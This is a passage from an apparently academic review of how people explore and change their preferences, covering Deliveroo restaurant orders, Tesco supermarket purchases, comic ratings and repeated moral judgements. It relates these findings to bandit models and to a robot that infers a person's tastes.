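Otto and colleagues' results suggest another explanation. They examined 53,118 restaurant choices on the review site Yelp, comparing each restaurant with others of the same type in the same neighbourhood. People chose the highest-rated restaurant in a group less often when the group's average rating was higher. Otto and colleagues attribute this to people judging each option relative to the others, which makes the best one stand out less among good alternatives. Customers in a city full of good restaurants might therefore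 spread their orders widely without trying to learn anything.

### Learning about kinds of restaurant

The third finding is that customers generalise, using the features of restaurants they have tried to judge which untried ones are promising. One meal therefore changes their value estimates for many restaurants, whereas in a plain bandit model it changes only the estimate for the restaurant that served it.

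In *Generalization guides human exploration in vast decision spaces*, Wu, Schulz and colleagues (2018) had studied this kind of learning in the laboratory. They gave people bandits whose arms were arranged in space, with neighbouring arms giving similar rewards. Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that predicts unknown values from known values nearby, described people's learning well. For restaurants, "nearby" can mean similar in cuisine or price.

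Suppose a customer eats at restaurant j and gives it a rating of r. The method changes the estimate m for every restaurant i:

m(i) ← m(i) + [k(i, j) / (k(j, j) + σ²)] · (r − m(j))

Here k(i, j) is the covariance between the two restaurants, which is larger the more alike the customer expects them to be, and σ² is the variance between meals at the same restaurant. This update is the delta rule with a separate learning rate for each restaurant, high for the one the customer has just tried, lower for similar ones, and zero for unrelated ones. The meal also makes the customer more certain about similar restaurants, reducing the variance of each estimate by k(i, j)² / (k(j, j) + σ²).

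To decide where to order next, the customer adds an uncertainty bonus to each estimate:

m(i) + β · s(i)

where s(i) is the standard deviation of the customer's belief about restaurant i, and β is how much they value uncertainty.

For example, a customer might be choosing among three restaurants they have never tried, two Thai and one selling pizza. They expect 3.5 stars from each, with a standard deviation of 1, and meals at the same place also vary with a standard deviation of 1. They expect the quality of the two Thai places to have a correlation of 0.8, and the pizza place to be unrelated to either. A five-star meal at the first Thai place raises the customer's estimate for it to 4.25 and for the second Thai place to 4.10, while the estimate for the pizza place stays at 3.5. With β = 2, the scores are 5.66, 5.75 and 5.50. The customer therefore orders next from the second Thai place,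 which looks almost as good as the first and is less familiar.

Generalisation and the uncertainty bonus can each be present or absent, which gives four possible models. In this example, they predict the following next orders:

| Model | After a five-star meal at the first Thai place | After a two-star meal there |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | First Thai place | Second Thai place or pizza, equally likely |
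| Uncertainty bonus only | First Thai place | Second Thai place or pizza, equally likely |
| Generalisation only | First Thai place | Pizza |
| Both | Second Thai place | Pizza |

Customers go from a good meal to a similar restaurant they have never tried only if they both generalize across similar restaurants and favor ones they are uncertain about. Schulz and colleagues found that a model with both tendencies fitted the delivery orders best, ahead of models in which customers treat every restaurant separately or care only about how good a restaurant is likely to be.

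Wu and colleagues also found that people in the laboratory generalised less than the arms' true similarity justified, and that this sometimes helped them. Generalising less plausibly helps because a person who expects all Thai restaurants to be the same will give up on the cuisine after one bad meal.

### Whether the platform or the customer generalises

No experimenter assigned restaurants to these customers, so something other than learning could have produced the same patterns. The most serious alternative is the platform's own ranking of restaurants. Deliveroo says in *Ranking and referencing our partners* that it ranks restaurants mainly by how likely the user is to order from them, taking into account the user's order history and any preference for a type of cuisine. If a customer orders Thai food and the app then moves other Thai restaurants up the list, the customer's next new restaurant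 is likely to be Thai even if they have not generalised from one Thai restaurant to others.

These are the current rules, and the ranking may have worked differently in 2018, but any ranking that responds to past orders would cause the same problem. If a platform ranked recently joined restaurants higher, that could also make customers appear to prefer uncertain options.

The models that Schulz and colleagues compared address the difficulty Gershman describes because they include both expected reward and uncertainty. But they do not remove the effect of the ranking. To do that, researchers would need to know which restaurants each customer saw and in what order, and ideally to shuffle the list at random for some customers. The published version of the study is appropriately more cautious in its conclusions than the preprint.

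### Whether stars measure enjoyment

Deliveroo asks customers for a rating after each order, but customers don't have to give one. Missing ratings matter if people are more likely to rate some meals than others. Suppose a restaurant is good 60% of the time, and a customer rates every bad meal but only half of the good ones. Only 43% of the ratings will then be for good meals. A model that learns from those ratings will underestimate how much the customer likes the restaurant, and may misinterpret repeat orders from a favourite restaurant as tolerance of bad food.

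The ratings that customers do give also reflect more than enjoyment. Otto and colleagues found that people's Yelp ratings of a restaurant varied with the ratings of the restaurants they had not chosen, so the same meal could get a different star rating in a different neighbourhood.

*The Bright Side of Lower Quality* (Carrera, Martínez-de-Albéniz and Sosa, 2026) uses reviews from Barcelona and Paris to separate diners' choice of a restaurant from their later satisfaction. According to a summary from IESE, a Spanish business school, a higher rating makes people more likely to choose a restaurant but not to enjoy it more. People who go to a restaurant rated lower than their usual ones expect less and may be pleasantly surprised.

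A bandit model will misjudge how much a customer would gain by switching between a cheap café and an expensive restaurant if four stars means "better than I expected" at the café and "slightly disappointing" at the restaurant. Still, ratings reflect enjoyment more closely than the points in a laboratory game do.

### Learning or wanting a change

Two months is long enough to see people try new restaurants but too short to see whether they settle on favorites. Most customers placed only about eight orders, so there is little evidence about whether a switch from Thai food to pizza reflects learning or satiation.

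Generalisation helps somewhat in distinguishing learning from satiation. After a good Thai meal, a customer who wants to learn has a reason to try another Thai restaurant, while one who wants a change has a reason to avoid it. Exploration towards restaurants that resemble past successes therefore fits learning better than satiation, unless the ranking caused it. But a customer may both learn and want a change, and the two effects could partly cancel out in the averages.

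The results may also be specific to restaurant meals, since supermarket shoppers become less likely to explore the longer they repeat a choice. Even when ordering meals, customers may not always favour the options they are less certain about, because Abir and colleagues found that people in the laboratory avoided such options when they knew least about all their options.

### What a robot could do with this

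A robot in the assistive bandit has to interpret a person's requests differently if the person generalises. Suppose the robot orders from the first Thai place for the customer in the example, who both generalises and values uncertainty. The robot can infer that the meal earned five stars if the customer next asks for the second Thai place, and four or fewer if they ask for pizza.

A robot that assumes win-stay-lose-shift would misinterpret the first case. It would see the customer leave the first Thai place, conclude that the meal was bad, and start avoiding the kind of food the customer had just enjoyed. To interpret a switch correctly, the robot has to consider how similar the new restaurant is to the old one.

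Generalisation also reduces the amount of exploration needed. The robot in Proposition 2 has to keep returning to every arm, which is impractical with 155 restaurants. If the person applies what they learn about one restaurant to similar ones, the robot can order from a few restaurants that each represent many others. In the example, a meal at either Thai place reduces the customer's total variance by 0.82, compared with 0.50 for a pizza. With ten similar Thai places, one Thai meal would reduce it by 3.38.

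A person who generalises can also make larger mistakes. After a two-star meal at the first Thai place, the customer's estimate for every untried Thai place falls from 3.5 to 2.9 stars. A greedy customer would then avoid the whole cuisine. If the robot orders from a second Thai place and the meal earns five stars, the estimate for the remaining untried places returns to 3.5. The robot has the best chance of this if it picks a Thai restaurant unlike the first.

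Recommender systems already use parts of this approach to learn about customers. The American delivery company DoorDash finds patterns in a customer's restaurant orders, such as dietary habits and usual price range, and applies them to groceries and other categories where it has little data on that customer. Zhu and Van Roy (2021) point out that a system needs far less data if it chooses recommendations that will draw informative feedback.

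In both cases the system learns about the customer. The meal that gives the system the most information may teach the customer little, for instance if they already know they dislike the dish and the system has not yet learned this. A robot meant to help someone discover their own tastes has to estimate what that person is still unsure about and know which restaurants they consider alike. A customer who cares mainly about spiciness may learn more about a Sichuan restaurant from a spicy Thai curry than from a mild Cantonese soup, even if a catalogue groups restaurants by cuisine.

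## Supermarket purchases: shoppers who explore less the longer they repeat

Supermarket shoppers seem to become less likely to try another product the longer they have bought the same one, whereas Deliveroo's customers leaned towards restaurants they knew less about. *Coherency-maximizing exploration in the supermarket* (Riefer, Prior, Blair, Pavey and Love, 2017) reports this pattern in about five years of purchases by more than 280,000 customers of Tesco, a British supermarket chain. It proposes that people change their preferences to match their recent choices. If so, a shopper's growing loyalty is a change in taste, and a model of someone learning about fixed tastes misdescribes it.

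### What a learner would do

Manufacturers change their recipes, so a coffee that disappointed a shopper last year may be better now. *The Nature of Belief-Directed Exploratory Choice in Human Decision-Making* (Knox, Otto and colleagues, 2012) describes a bandit whose rewards change over time, where a person has to weigh the current favourite against lesser-known options that have done worse in the past. During a run of repeat purchases, the shopper learns nothing new about the other options and grows less certain of them, which makes exploring more worthwhile.

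Suppose a shopper expects 4 stars from their usual coffee and 3.5 from a rival, and scores each by adding an uncertainty bonus of one standard deviation. Buying the usual coffee every week keeps its standard deviation at 0.3, so its score stays at 4.3. The rival's standard deviation also starts at 0.3, but its variance grows by 0.04 a week, so its score rises from 3.8 to 4.2 after ten weeks and passes 4.3 after fourteen. A shopper who also chose with some randomness would become steadily more likely to switch the longer they kept buying the usual coffee.

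Earlier studies found that the longer people playing for money had taken a reward of known value, the more likely they were to choose an uncertain one next, according to a University College London press release carried by Neuroscience News (2017).

### What the shoppers did

Love explained the method to Bainbridge, in *When people are willing to try new products*. The team used loyalty-card records for beer, bread, coffee, toilet paper, washing detergent and yogurt. They kept shoppers with at least 50 purchases in a category, which left between 39,105 and 79,988 purchase histories per category. To each history they fitted a logistic regression with a single predictor, the number of times in a row, n, that the shopper had bought the same product. If p is the probability of trying something else, such a regression has the form

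ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·n

The coffee drinker in the example would have a positive b, but real shoppers generally became less likely to explore as a run went on. Only about one in ten became more likely to. In an invented example of a negative b, a shopper who starts with a 30% chance of switching and has b = −0.1 would have a 14% chance after ten repeats. Shoppers who showed the general pattern strongly for one kind of product tended to show it for the others too. Once a shopper broke a run, the cycle started again.

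The team also studied coupons. Their first data set included only redeemed coupons, so they measured how quickly shoppers used them. Shoppers on a long run of repeat purchases were faster to redeem a coupon for the product they were already buying and slower to redeem one for a new product. The team then sent coupons to thousands of people and predicted who would use them. Those who had recently switched brands were twice as likely as others to use a coupon to try a new product.

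The second coupon study is more useful because it also includes coupons that shoppers ignored. But it compares different shoppers, and someone who has just switched brands is more likely to be a frequent switcher. Sending the same shopper coupons at different points in a run of repeat purchases would better test whether the run itself makes shoppers explore less.

### Whether this counts against bandit models

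Growing loyalty alone does not contradict a bandit model. If the rewards are fixed, a good learner tries several products and then settles down. But shoppers settling down in this way should have explored less in later years, and Love told Bainbridge that exploration rates were the same in the first two and a half years as in the last.

A mixture of loyal and restless shoppers could also produce this decline in switching. Suppose half of all shoppers switch coffees on 5% of their purchases and the other half on 50%, and these rates never change. At the first opportunity, 27.5% of shoppers switch. Among those who have repeated three times, 10.7% switch, and after five repeats 6.7% do, because most of the restless shoppers have already switched and are no longer counted. Fitting the regression to each shopper separately removes this problem, which is why the team required 50 purchases per shopper.

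It does not remove a similar mixture within one person. A shopper with fixed tastes might like half the coffees they try, and switch away from a coffee they like on 5% of purchases and from one they dislike on 50%. The arithmetic is the same as before, so this shopper's chance of switching also falls from 27.5% to 6.7% over five repeats, because longer runs are more likely to be on coffees they like.

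The steady rate of exploration over five years doesn't rule out this explanation either, if something keeps prompting people to try other products. Love said he did not know why people eventually explore, and suggested that their usual product might be missing from the shelf. The regression also left out prices, so a series of special offers could look like a period when shoppers were more inclined to explore.

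*Exploratory decision-making in complex environments*, Riefer's doctoral thesis, reports two laboratory experiments with subjective outcomes, such as the taste of food, whose results agree with the supermarket data (Riefer and Love, 2016). However, MIT research described by PsyPost, and tested on the diaper purchases of 262 households, suggests that shoppers give each product a simple score and choose the highest, much as someone using the Gittins index would. The supermarket result is therefore good evidence against learners that switch mainly because they grow more uncertain about neglected products, but it does not rule out other bandit learners.

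Purchase records also cannot show that anyone's liking changed. Collins's habit process, which strengthens a choice each time a person makes it, would produce the same longer and longer runs of repeat purchases even if the shopper liked the coffee no more than at the start. To find out whether choosing something makes a person like it more, researchers have to ask people how much they like it before and after they choose it.

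### Whether people come to like what they choose

In 1956, the psychologist Jack Brehm ran a "free-choice" experiment in which people rated several items, chose between two they had rated about equally, and then rated everything again. Ratings of the chosen item rose and ratings of the rejected one fell. Many later experiments found the same.

Psychologists have two main explanations for why choosing changes people's preferences. In cognitive dissonance theory, a person who gives up an attractive option feels uncomfortable, and relieves the discomfort by revaluing both options. In self-perception theory, people find out what they like partly by observing what they choose. This is a kind of learning, but from their own behaviour rather than from a reward.

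Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, explain an objection that Keith Chen and Jane Risen published in 2010. Ratings are noisy, so two items with the same rating are rarely liked equally. Suppose a person's true liking is 6.5 for one poster and 7.5 for another, but they rate both at 7. Asked to choose, they will probably take the second. When they rate the posters again, the ratings will average 6.5 and 7.5, so the chosen poster will be rated one point higher than the rejected one even though the person's liking for each hasn't changed.

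Izuma and Murayama simulated people with fixed preferences and found that the gap appears after hard choices and almost vanishes after easy ones. Dissonance theory predicts the same pattern, so finding it in an experiment does not distinguish the theory from the artefact. Chen and Risen also demonstrated the problem with real participants, who rated the items twice before choosing. Ratings had already risen for the items they later chose. Choosing before the second rating had no detectable additional effect in Chen and Risen's first experiment. In another, with choices designed to matter more, the additional effect just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

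Another remedy is to make sure the choice cannot reflect what the person already likes. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, asked 21 people to rate how happy they would be to holiday in each of 80 places. They then told participants that the names of two of these places would flash up too briefly to read, and asked them to choose one by pressing a button. In fact, only strings of symbols appeared, for two milliseconds. After the button press, the screen showed two destinations and marked the one the participant had supposedly chosen.

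Participants later rated the "chosen" places higher than before, by less than about 0.12 points on a six-point scale, while their ratings of the "rejected" places did not change. In two further experiments, with 19 and 20 people, a computer openly made the choice and ratings did not change. Chen and Risen's objection does not apply, because chance alone decided which places people "chose".

The effect is small, however. In Medical Xpress' *Current decisions shape your future preferences* (2010), Sharot called it "much smaller" than the effect of ordinary choices and accepted that the critics had found a real flaw. Izuma and Murayama combined four studies that had addressed the objection and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.42). The average in an earlier analysis of 18 studies was 0.61.

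Supermarket runs last for months, so it matters how long the shift in preference persists. In *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*, Sharot, Fleming and colleagues (2012) had people choose between holiday destinations and found higher ratings for the chosen ones about three years later. But only nine people who had made their own choices came back, and Izuma and Murayama point out that the researchers did not report a significant difference from the control group at that stage. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes an experiment in Singapore that used "choice blindness", in which the experimenter secretly swaps what a person has chosen. It found no differences in people's ratings of faces two weeks later.

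A more basic difference between these experiments and shopping is that participants said how much they expected to enjoy a holiday they never took. In bandit terms, choosing changed their value estimates but may not have affected the rewards. A shopper drinks the coffee, which may correct an inflated estimate. The 2012 paper cites a study by Victor Vroom and Edward Deci in which experience of the chosen option reduced its overvaluation.

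Coppin, Delplanque and colleagues (2012), in *When Flexibility Is Stable*, came closer to measuring enjoyment by having people smell and rate odours. A week later, people still rated the odours they had chosen more favourably. But they had chosen freely, and Izuma and Murayama list this work among the studies most vulnerable to Chen and Risen's objection. The evidence that choosing changes what people expect to enjoy is therefore fairly good, but much weaker for what they actually enjoy.

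### Preferences that seek coherence

Hornsby and Love (2020), in *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time*, turned the idea into a model that could explain the supermarket runs. Each option i has attributes oᵢⱼ, such as the strength or price of a coffee. The person has an ideal value pⱼ for each attribute and pays it a certain amount of attention wⱼ. An option's appeal falls with its distance from the ideal:

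a(i) = −γ √(Σⱼ wⱼ (oᵢⱼ − pⱼ)²)

The person chooses option i with a probability proportional to exp(a(i)). The parameter γ controls how strongly they favour the closer option. After each choice, they shift their ideal and their attention in a way that makes that choice more likely next time. This model contains no reward, whereas the delta rule moves an estimate towards the reward.

Suppose coffee strength runs from 0 to 1, the person's ideal is 0.5, and the shop sells a mild coffee at 0.2 and a strong one at 0.8. The person is equally likely to choose either at first. With γ = 5, a learning rate of 0.02 and attention held at 1, choosing the strong coffee moves the ideal to 0.60 and raises the chance of choosing it again to 73%. A second strong coffee moves the ideal to 0.65 and the chance to 82%. If the person had happened to choose the mild coffee both times, they would have become equally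 attached to it.

Because the person's preferences concern attributes, choosing one option also changes how much they like other options that share its attributes. Hornsby and Love tested this with 966 people who designed a toy robot and then saw a second robot with all the features they had rejected. Both robots turned around to reveal patterns that the computer had assigned at random. People tended to prefer the pattern found only on their own robot to the one found only on the other. However, the other robot was frowning, and participants read in the instructions that it disliked their design, so they may simply have disliked anything associated with it.

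In a second experiment, 953 Americans voted for one of two candidates on trivial grounds, such as whether the candidate liked cats or dogs. The candidates then revealed opposing views, assigned at random, on abortion, immigration or trade. On a 100-point scale, median agreement with the right-wing view was 56 among people whose candidate held it and 39 among the rest. The groups overlapped so much that a random member of the first would agree more with the right-wing view than a random member of the second only about 56% of the time. The difference was clear among Republicans but not quite significant among Democrats.

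Random assignment protects both experiments from Chen and Risen's objection. But participants answered within moments of choosing, and the voters used a slider that showed which candidate they had picked. Some voters may have answered to stay consistent with their vote, without changing their minds about abortion.

### How both purchase studies can be right

The supermarket and delivery studies, which share Love as an author, conflict less directly than they seem to. Riefer and colleagues measured when shoppers leave a product they have been buying. Schulz and colleagues' evidence for directed exploration concerns which restaurants customers favour when both expected quality and uncertainty are considered. A person could become less likely to leave a favourite with each repeat and still pick something unfamiliar and promising when they do leave.

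The two groups also differed in how much experience they had. Delivery customers had about eight orders each on record and still had most of their city's restaurants to try, while every shopper in the supermarket study had bought from the category at least 50 times. Someone who has bought toilet paper 50 times has little left to learn about it and may prefer not to think about it. People order restaurant meals partly because they enjoy variety, and they have more to gain from finding a better meal.

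Mehlhorn, Newell and colleagues (2015) point out in *Unpacking the Exploration–Exploitation Tradeoff* that what counts as exploring depends on how finely one divides the options. A customer who moves from one Thai restaurant to another is exploring restaurants but repeating a cuisine. Hornsby and Love's model also predicts this move, because choosing Thai food draws the person's ideal towards it. But the model makes the same prediction whether the first meal was good or bad, and delivery customers responded to how good their meals were. Any account of the delivery orders therefore has to include learning from rewards, even if choosing also changes preferences. Hornsby and Love treat exploration as separate from the drive for coherence and suggest that more directed exploration could be added to their model.

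Researchers could test each finding on the other set of records by checking whether delivery customers become less likely to leave a restaurant as a run of orders lengthens, and whether shoppers who end a run favour the products they know least about.

### What a robot should do if repetition builds preference

A robot that always follows a person's most frequent suggestion works well for someone who already knows what they like. But if repetition builds liking, how often a person suggests an option depends partly on their earlier choices. The robot would treat the person's growing consistency as evidence that it had found their favourite, even though chance choices in the first few rounds might have produced that preference.

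Whether this harms the person is less clear than in the lock-in example. Suppose two coffees are both worth 0.5 at first, and drinking them regularly raises coffee A to 0.7 and coffee B to 0.9. After a few weeks of A, the person is right to prefer it, because a single cup of B would still be worth only 0.5. But drinking B regularly would eventually give them 0.2 more per cup. The robot from Proposition 2, which returns to each arm in isolated and increasingly rare rounds, would never discover this if the gains fade between widely spaced cups. It would have to try B for several weeks in a row, which would leave the person worse off at first.

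Who makes the choice may also matter. In the holiday experiments, ratings rose only when people believed they had chosen for themselves. If the same is true of coffee, a robot that orders a coffee on its own initiative will build less attachment to it than one that persuades the person to ask for it. However, Hornsby and Love cite nutrition studies in which eating more of an ingredient such as salt increased people's desire for it, and this effect of exposure could happen no matter who orders.

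Hornsby and Love warn that recommender systems may add to the effect, since offering people more of what they have chosen narrows their options while their preferences are also narrowing. They suggest recommending healthier foods that resemble what a person already likes. In his interview with Bainbridge, Love advised marketers to wait until a customer has just broken a run of repeat purchases, when the customer is open to almost anything. That would also be the best time for a robot to suggest an alternative, but if choices build preferences, it is also when the suggestion is most likely to start a new attachment.

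## Comic ratings: enjoyment that depends on the order of exposure

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested whether repetition changes enjoyment itself, which purchase records cannot show. Their study, *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, used comics, which people can read quickly and seldom have strong feelings about in advance.

### The same comics in two orders

The researchers took five series from the website GoComics: a family strip, an office strip, a gag comic, and political cartoons by a conservative and a liberal. American crowdworkers read 50 comics in under 30 minutes and rated their enjoyment of each from 1 to 9. They also answered attention-check questions, such as how many characters a comic showed. The analysis covers the 316 people who passed them.

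Two of the groups read the comics in a fixed order. One group of 40 people read the series in rotation, one comic from each, ten times over. The other group, of 38, read them in blocks, with ten comics from one series, then ten from the next. Both groups read the same ten comics from each series.

If tastes are fixed, both groups should give a series the same average rating, apart from chance differences. Learning should not affect the ratings, because it changes value estimates, not rewards. Choosing a series could not have made these readers like it more, because they did not choose any.

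The table shows how much higher each series' average rating was in rotation than in blocks. A negative number means readers liked the series better in blocks.

| Series | All readers | Daily comic readers | Less frequent readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political (liberal) | 0.57 | −0.66 | 1.48 |
| Political (conservative) | 0.45 | −0.69 | 1.27 |
| Family | 0.29 | −0.39 | 0.78 |
| Gag | 0.13 | −0.56 | 0.64 |
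| Office | 0.05 | −0.65 | 0.55 |

Across all readers combined, Liu and colleagues found statistically significant gaps for the political and family series. The largest gap was 0.57 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.84). They concluded that preferences can change within half an hour.

### Fatigue and generous raters

Readers who tire of comics in general could also produce a gap between the two orders, because the block order puts each series in a separate part of the session. The last series comes 18 places later on average in blocks than in rotation. If ratings fell by 0.03 points with every comic, whatever the series, the last series would be rated 0.54 points lower in blocks.

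The first series would then show an equally large gap in the other direction. Both groups saw the same 50 comics, one in each of the session's 50 places, so an effect that depends only on a comic's place in the session would cancel out across the five series. The actual gaps average 0.30 in favour of rotation, which this kind of fatigue cannot explain.

Chance could explain the rotation group's higher averages. Some people rate everything highly, and a few more of them in that group would raise all five averages together. The confidence intervals don't account for this because they come from resampling single ratings, as if 40 readers who each rated ten comics were 400 separate people. The paper describes a significance test that shuffles whole people between groups, which should avoid the problem. But the test's p-values are about what the narrow intervals imply, so it may also have treated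 ratings as independent.

A rough correction based on the spread of readers' total ratings puts the standard error of the average gap at about 0.25, so a gap of 0.30 could easily be chance. The error for a single series is probably at least as large, which would make even the gap of 0.57 borderline after allowing for five tests. Liu and colleagues also accepted a 10% risk of at least one false positive. At the more usual 5%, only the two political series would be significant, even if the reported p-values were right.

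The contrast between daily and less frequent readers is harder to dismiss. On average, less frequent readers rated comics 0.94 points higher in rotation, while daily readers rated them 0.59 points lower. By the same rough calculation, the difference of 1.5 points is about three standard errors. But there were only 33 daily readers, and the researchers split the sample to explore their main result, so the contrast needs to be tested on new data.

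If one group happened to have more generous raters, the gap in ratings between the groups would be present from the first comic, whereas a gap caused by satiation would widen as a block went on. Among less frequent readers, the gap widened over the session and within every series except the family strip. Among daily readers it stayed fairly steady, which looks more like a chance difference between the groups. The researchers drew these trends as fitted lines and did not test them. The trends suggest that less frequent readers tire of a series when they see it repeatedly, but give less reason to think that daily readers prefer repetition.

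People differ in how quickly they tire of things. *Identifying the temporal profiles of hedonic decline* distinguishes people whose enjoyment stays flat, declines steadily or starts to drop quickly. Daily comic readers may be people who tire slowly. Liu and colleagues also suggest that infrequent readers may like variety because they are exploring their interests. In that case exploring would be enjoyable in itself, whereas in the usual bandit model it is valuable only because it leads to better choices.

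Order might also affect how people use the rating scale. Otto and colleagues found that people's restaurant ratings depended on the alternatives. A reader who sees the comics in rotation has just seen four other kinds, and may judge the next comic against them.

### Enjoyment at the time and satisfaction afterwards

Of the other participants, 74 chose each series themselves and 164 read comics chosen by one of four bandit algorithms. Afterwards, everyone said whether the sequence had captured their preferences well.

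| How the comics were chosen | Average total rating | Said it captured their preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Explore-then-commit | 324.5 | 77% |
| UCB | 323.7 | 75% |
| By the reader | 319.4 | 81% |
| Fixed rotation | 316.5 | 78% |
| Thompson sampling | 312.4 | 73% |
| ε-greedy | 307.6 | 80% |
| Fixed blocks | 301.6 | 63% |

The explore-then-commit algorithm briefly samples each comic series and then recommends the one with the highest average rating. Readers who used it had the highest total enjoyment, but people who chose for themselves were the most satisfied afterwards. Readers who used ε-greedy were almost as satisfied, despite having the second-lowest total enjoyment.

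Liu and colleagues present this comparison as exploratory. The totals vary too much between people to show which algorithm is better, and most of the differences in satisfaction could also be due to chance. The clearest is the 18-point difference between people who chose for themselves and those who read in blocks, with a confidence interval of about 1 to 35 points. Still, a system that maximises the ratings people give as they read may not produce the sequence they later feel suited them best.

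Imperfect memory may contribute to the mismatch. Participants were about 90% accurate in saying whether they had read a comic, but only about 70% accurate in saying whether they had rated one five or higher, and 58% in the block group. A bandit learner needs some memory of how good past outcomes were, although a general impression of each series might be enough.

The data on the 74 people who chose for themselves include both their choices and how much they enjoyed the comics, whereas games with points don't measure enjoyment. Liu and colleagues did not fit learning policies to these choices, but others could do so with the published data.

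### Models in which choices change enjoyment

Repeated exposure typically reduces enjoyment, according to a review by Galak and Redden (2018), *The Properties and Antecedents of Hedonic Decline*. The decline can be brief. In *Is variety the spice of life?*, Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein (2011) had 106 people hear nine plays, either all of their favourite song or a mix of their top three. When the songs played back to back, enjoyment of the repeated favourite fell, and people preferred the mix. With one-minute breaks between songs, enjoyment did not fall reliably, and people preferred the repeated favourite. The comics study had no such breaks, so its results may not apply to someone who reads one strip a day.

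Several bandit models include this kind of decline and recovery. In "rotting" bandits, an arm's reward falls as the person uses it. In *Recovering Bandits* (2019), the reward depends on how long ago the person last chose the arm. *Stochastic Bandits with Delay-Dependent Payoffs* (2019) assumes that the average reward returns to its baseline after a set number of rounds that can differ between arms.

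Four of the comics researchers had earlier proposed a model in which satiation builds up and fades gradually. In this model, from Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, each arm has a satiation level s, which starts at zero and changes after every round:

s ← γ(s + u)

Here u is 1 if the person has just chosen the arm and 0 otherwise, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the share of satiation that remains. The full model adds random noise. The reward is b − λs, where b is the arm's base reward and λ measures how much satiation reduces enjoyment.

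Suppose series A has a base reward of 7, with γ = 0.5 and λ = 2, and series B always gives 5. Someone who reads only A enjoys the first comic at 7, the second at 6 and the third at 5.5, with later ones falling towards 5. Each A comic is still more enjoyable than B, so a reader who considers only the next comic never switches. If the reader alternates between the two series, enjoyment of A has time to recover and settles at 6.33. The average over both series is then 5.67, or 0.67 more per comic than reading A alone gives in the long run.

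Regret is usually measured against always choosing the best arm. That benchmark is too low here because people enjoy a mixture of the two series more than either one alone. A robot that finds a person's favourite series and keeps showing it would miss this gain, which it could provide by planning ahead.

These models treat each arm separately, but reading one political cartoon may affect how much a person enjoys another. *Explore-then-Commit for Nonstationary Linear Bandits with Latent Dynamics* (2025) allows for this with a hidden state x, which every choice u changes:

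x ← Ax + Bu + noise

The reward is uᵀCx plus noise, so it depends on how well the current choice, u, suits the state, x, that earlier choices have produced. The matrices A, B and C are unknown. The proposed algorithm first chooses at random to learn how the state behaves, then commits to a plan. Its regret bound grows as T^(2/3) over T rounds. In *Block Optimism for Nonstationary Bandits with Latent Linear Dynamics*, Hwang, Choi and colleagues (2026) reduced this to √T by planning in short blocks and revising the estimates after each one. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the two bounds are 464 and 100 after 10,000 rounds. Both algorithms use observed rewards, which the robot in the assistive bandit doesn't have. Hwang and colleagues also assume that the effect of each choice fades, which rules out permanent changes in taste.

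Repetition can also increase enjoyment. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, describe an experiment in which each extra view of a product shape raised its rating by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. In another, three 15-second looks at a painting lowered people's happiness with it by about 12 points out of 100. Their model of the first effect, known as mere exposure, moves a person's preferences π towards the features v of whatever they have just seen:

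π ← π + γ(v − π)

This resembles Hornsby and Love's model, except that the person does not have to choose the item. Here γ is the strength of the effect. Curmei and colleagues note that their models assume people already have preferences about things they have never seen. A newcomer to comics may be forming preferences and getting bored at the same time, so a model would need to include both.

### When exploring and satiation look the same

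Suppose two people are choosing between comic series A and B, and pick A whenever the two seem equally attractive. The first person knows their own tastes but gets tired of repetition. They have a base reward of 7 for both series, with γ = 0.5 and λ = 2, and always pick the one they would enjoy more at that moment. The second person gets a reward of exactly 7 from every comic but doesn't know this in advance, so they follow UCB.

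| Comic | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both people choose | A | B | A | B | A | B |
| Satiating person's enjoyment | 7 | 7 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.38 | 6.38 |
| Exploring person's enjoyment | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The two people's choices never diverge. The first switches because their enjoyment of the other series has had time to recover, and the second because they have tried the other series less. Liu and colleagues proved that when all arms share the same base reward and satiation, the first person's rule always cycles through them, and no other policy gives that person more enjoyment.

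A robot that only watches these choices cannot tell which person it is helping. If it decides that the person has explored enough and serves only A, the exploring person loses nothing, but the satiating person's enjoyment falls towards 5, compared with 6.33 if they had continued to alternate. Ratings would reveal the difference by the third comic. A long break would also help, because satiation would fade but the explorer's count of past choices would not.

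Asking for choices in advance is less reliable. In a second experiment by Galak and colleagues, 70 students chose ten pieces of classical music. With two-minute gaps between pieces, students who chose all ten in advance picked more variety and enjoyed the music less than those who chose one piece at a time. A person planning a week of lunches may likewise ask a robot for more variety than they will want.

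Stable differences between people can also look like learning. Someone who has always preferred a brand may seem to have learned to like it if the purchase record begins partway through their shopping history. *Disentangling Preferences and Learning in Brand Choice Models* combined shoppers' purchase records with a survey of their brand preferences. Without the survey, the model greatly overstated how much shoppers were learning. Other studies that infer learning from purchases alone may overstate it too.

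### When repeated judgements disagree

People also change their answers when they receive no reward to learn from. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in eight features, such as years of life gained, number of dependents and past violent crimes. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions, about 45 hours apart on average. Each session contained 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session.

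Participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated case about 6% to 20% of the time on average. They did so more often when they found the case difficult, weighed more features, or took longer to answer. This does not show that their moral views changed, since someone who finds two patients almost equally deserving may give either answer on a given day.

The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. The models agreed less as the time between sessions grew, but the effect was small (a correlation of −0.12). Random error alone should produce the same disagreement at any interval, so this is some evidence of real change.

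Keswani and colleagues divided participants at the median on both measures:

| Answers to repeated cases | Fitted models | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on fewer features |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Relied on fewer features |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features, with shifting weights |

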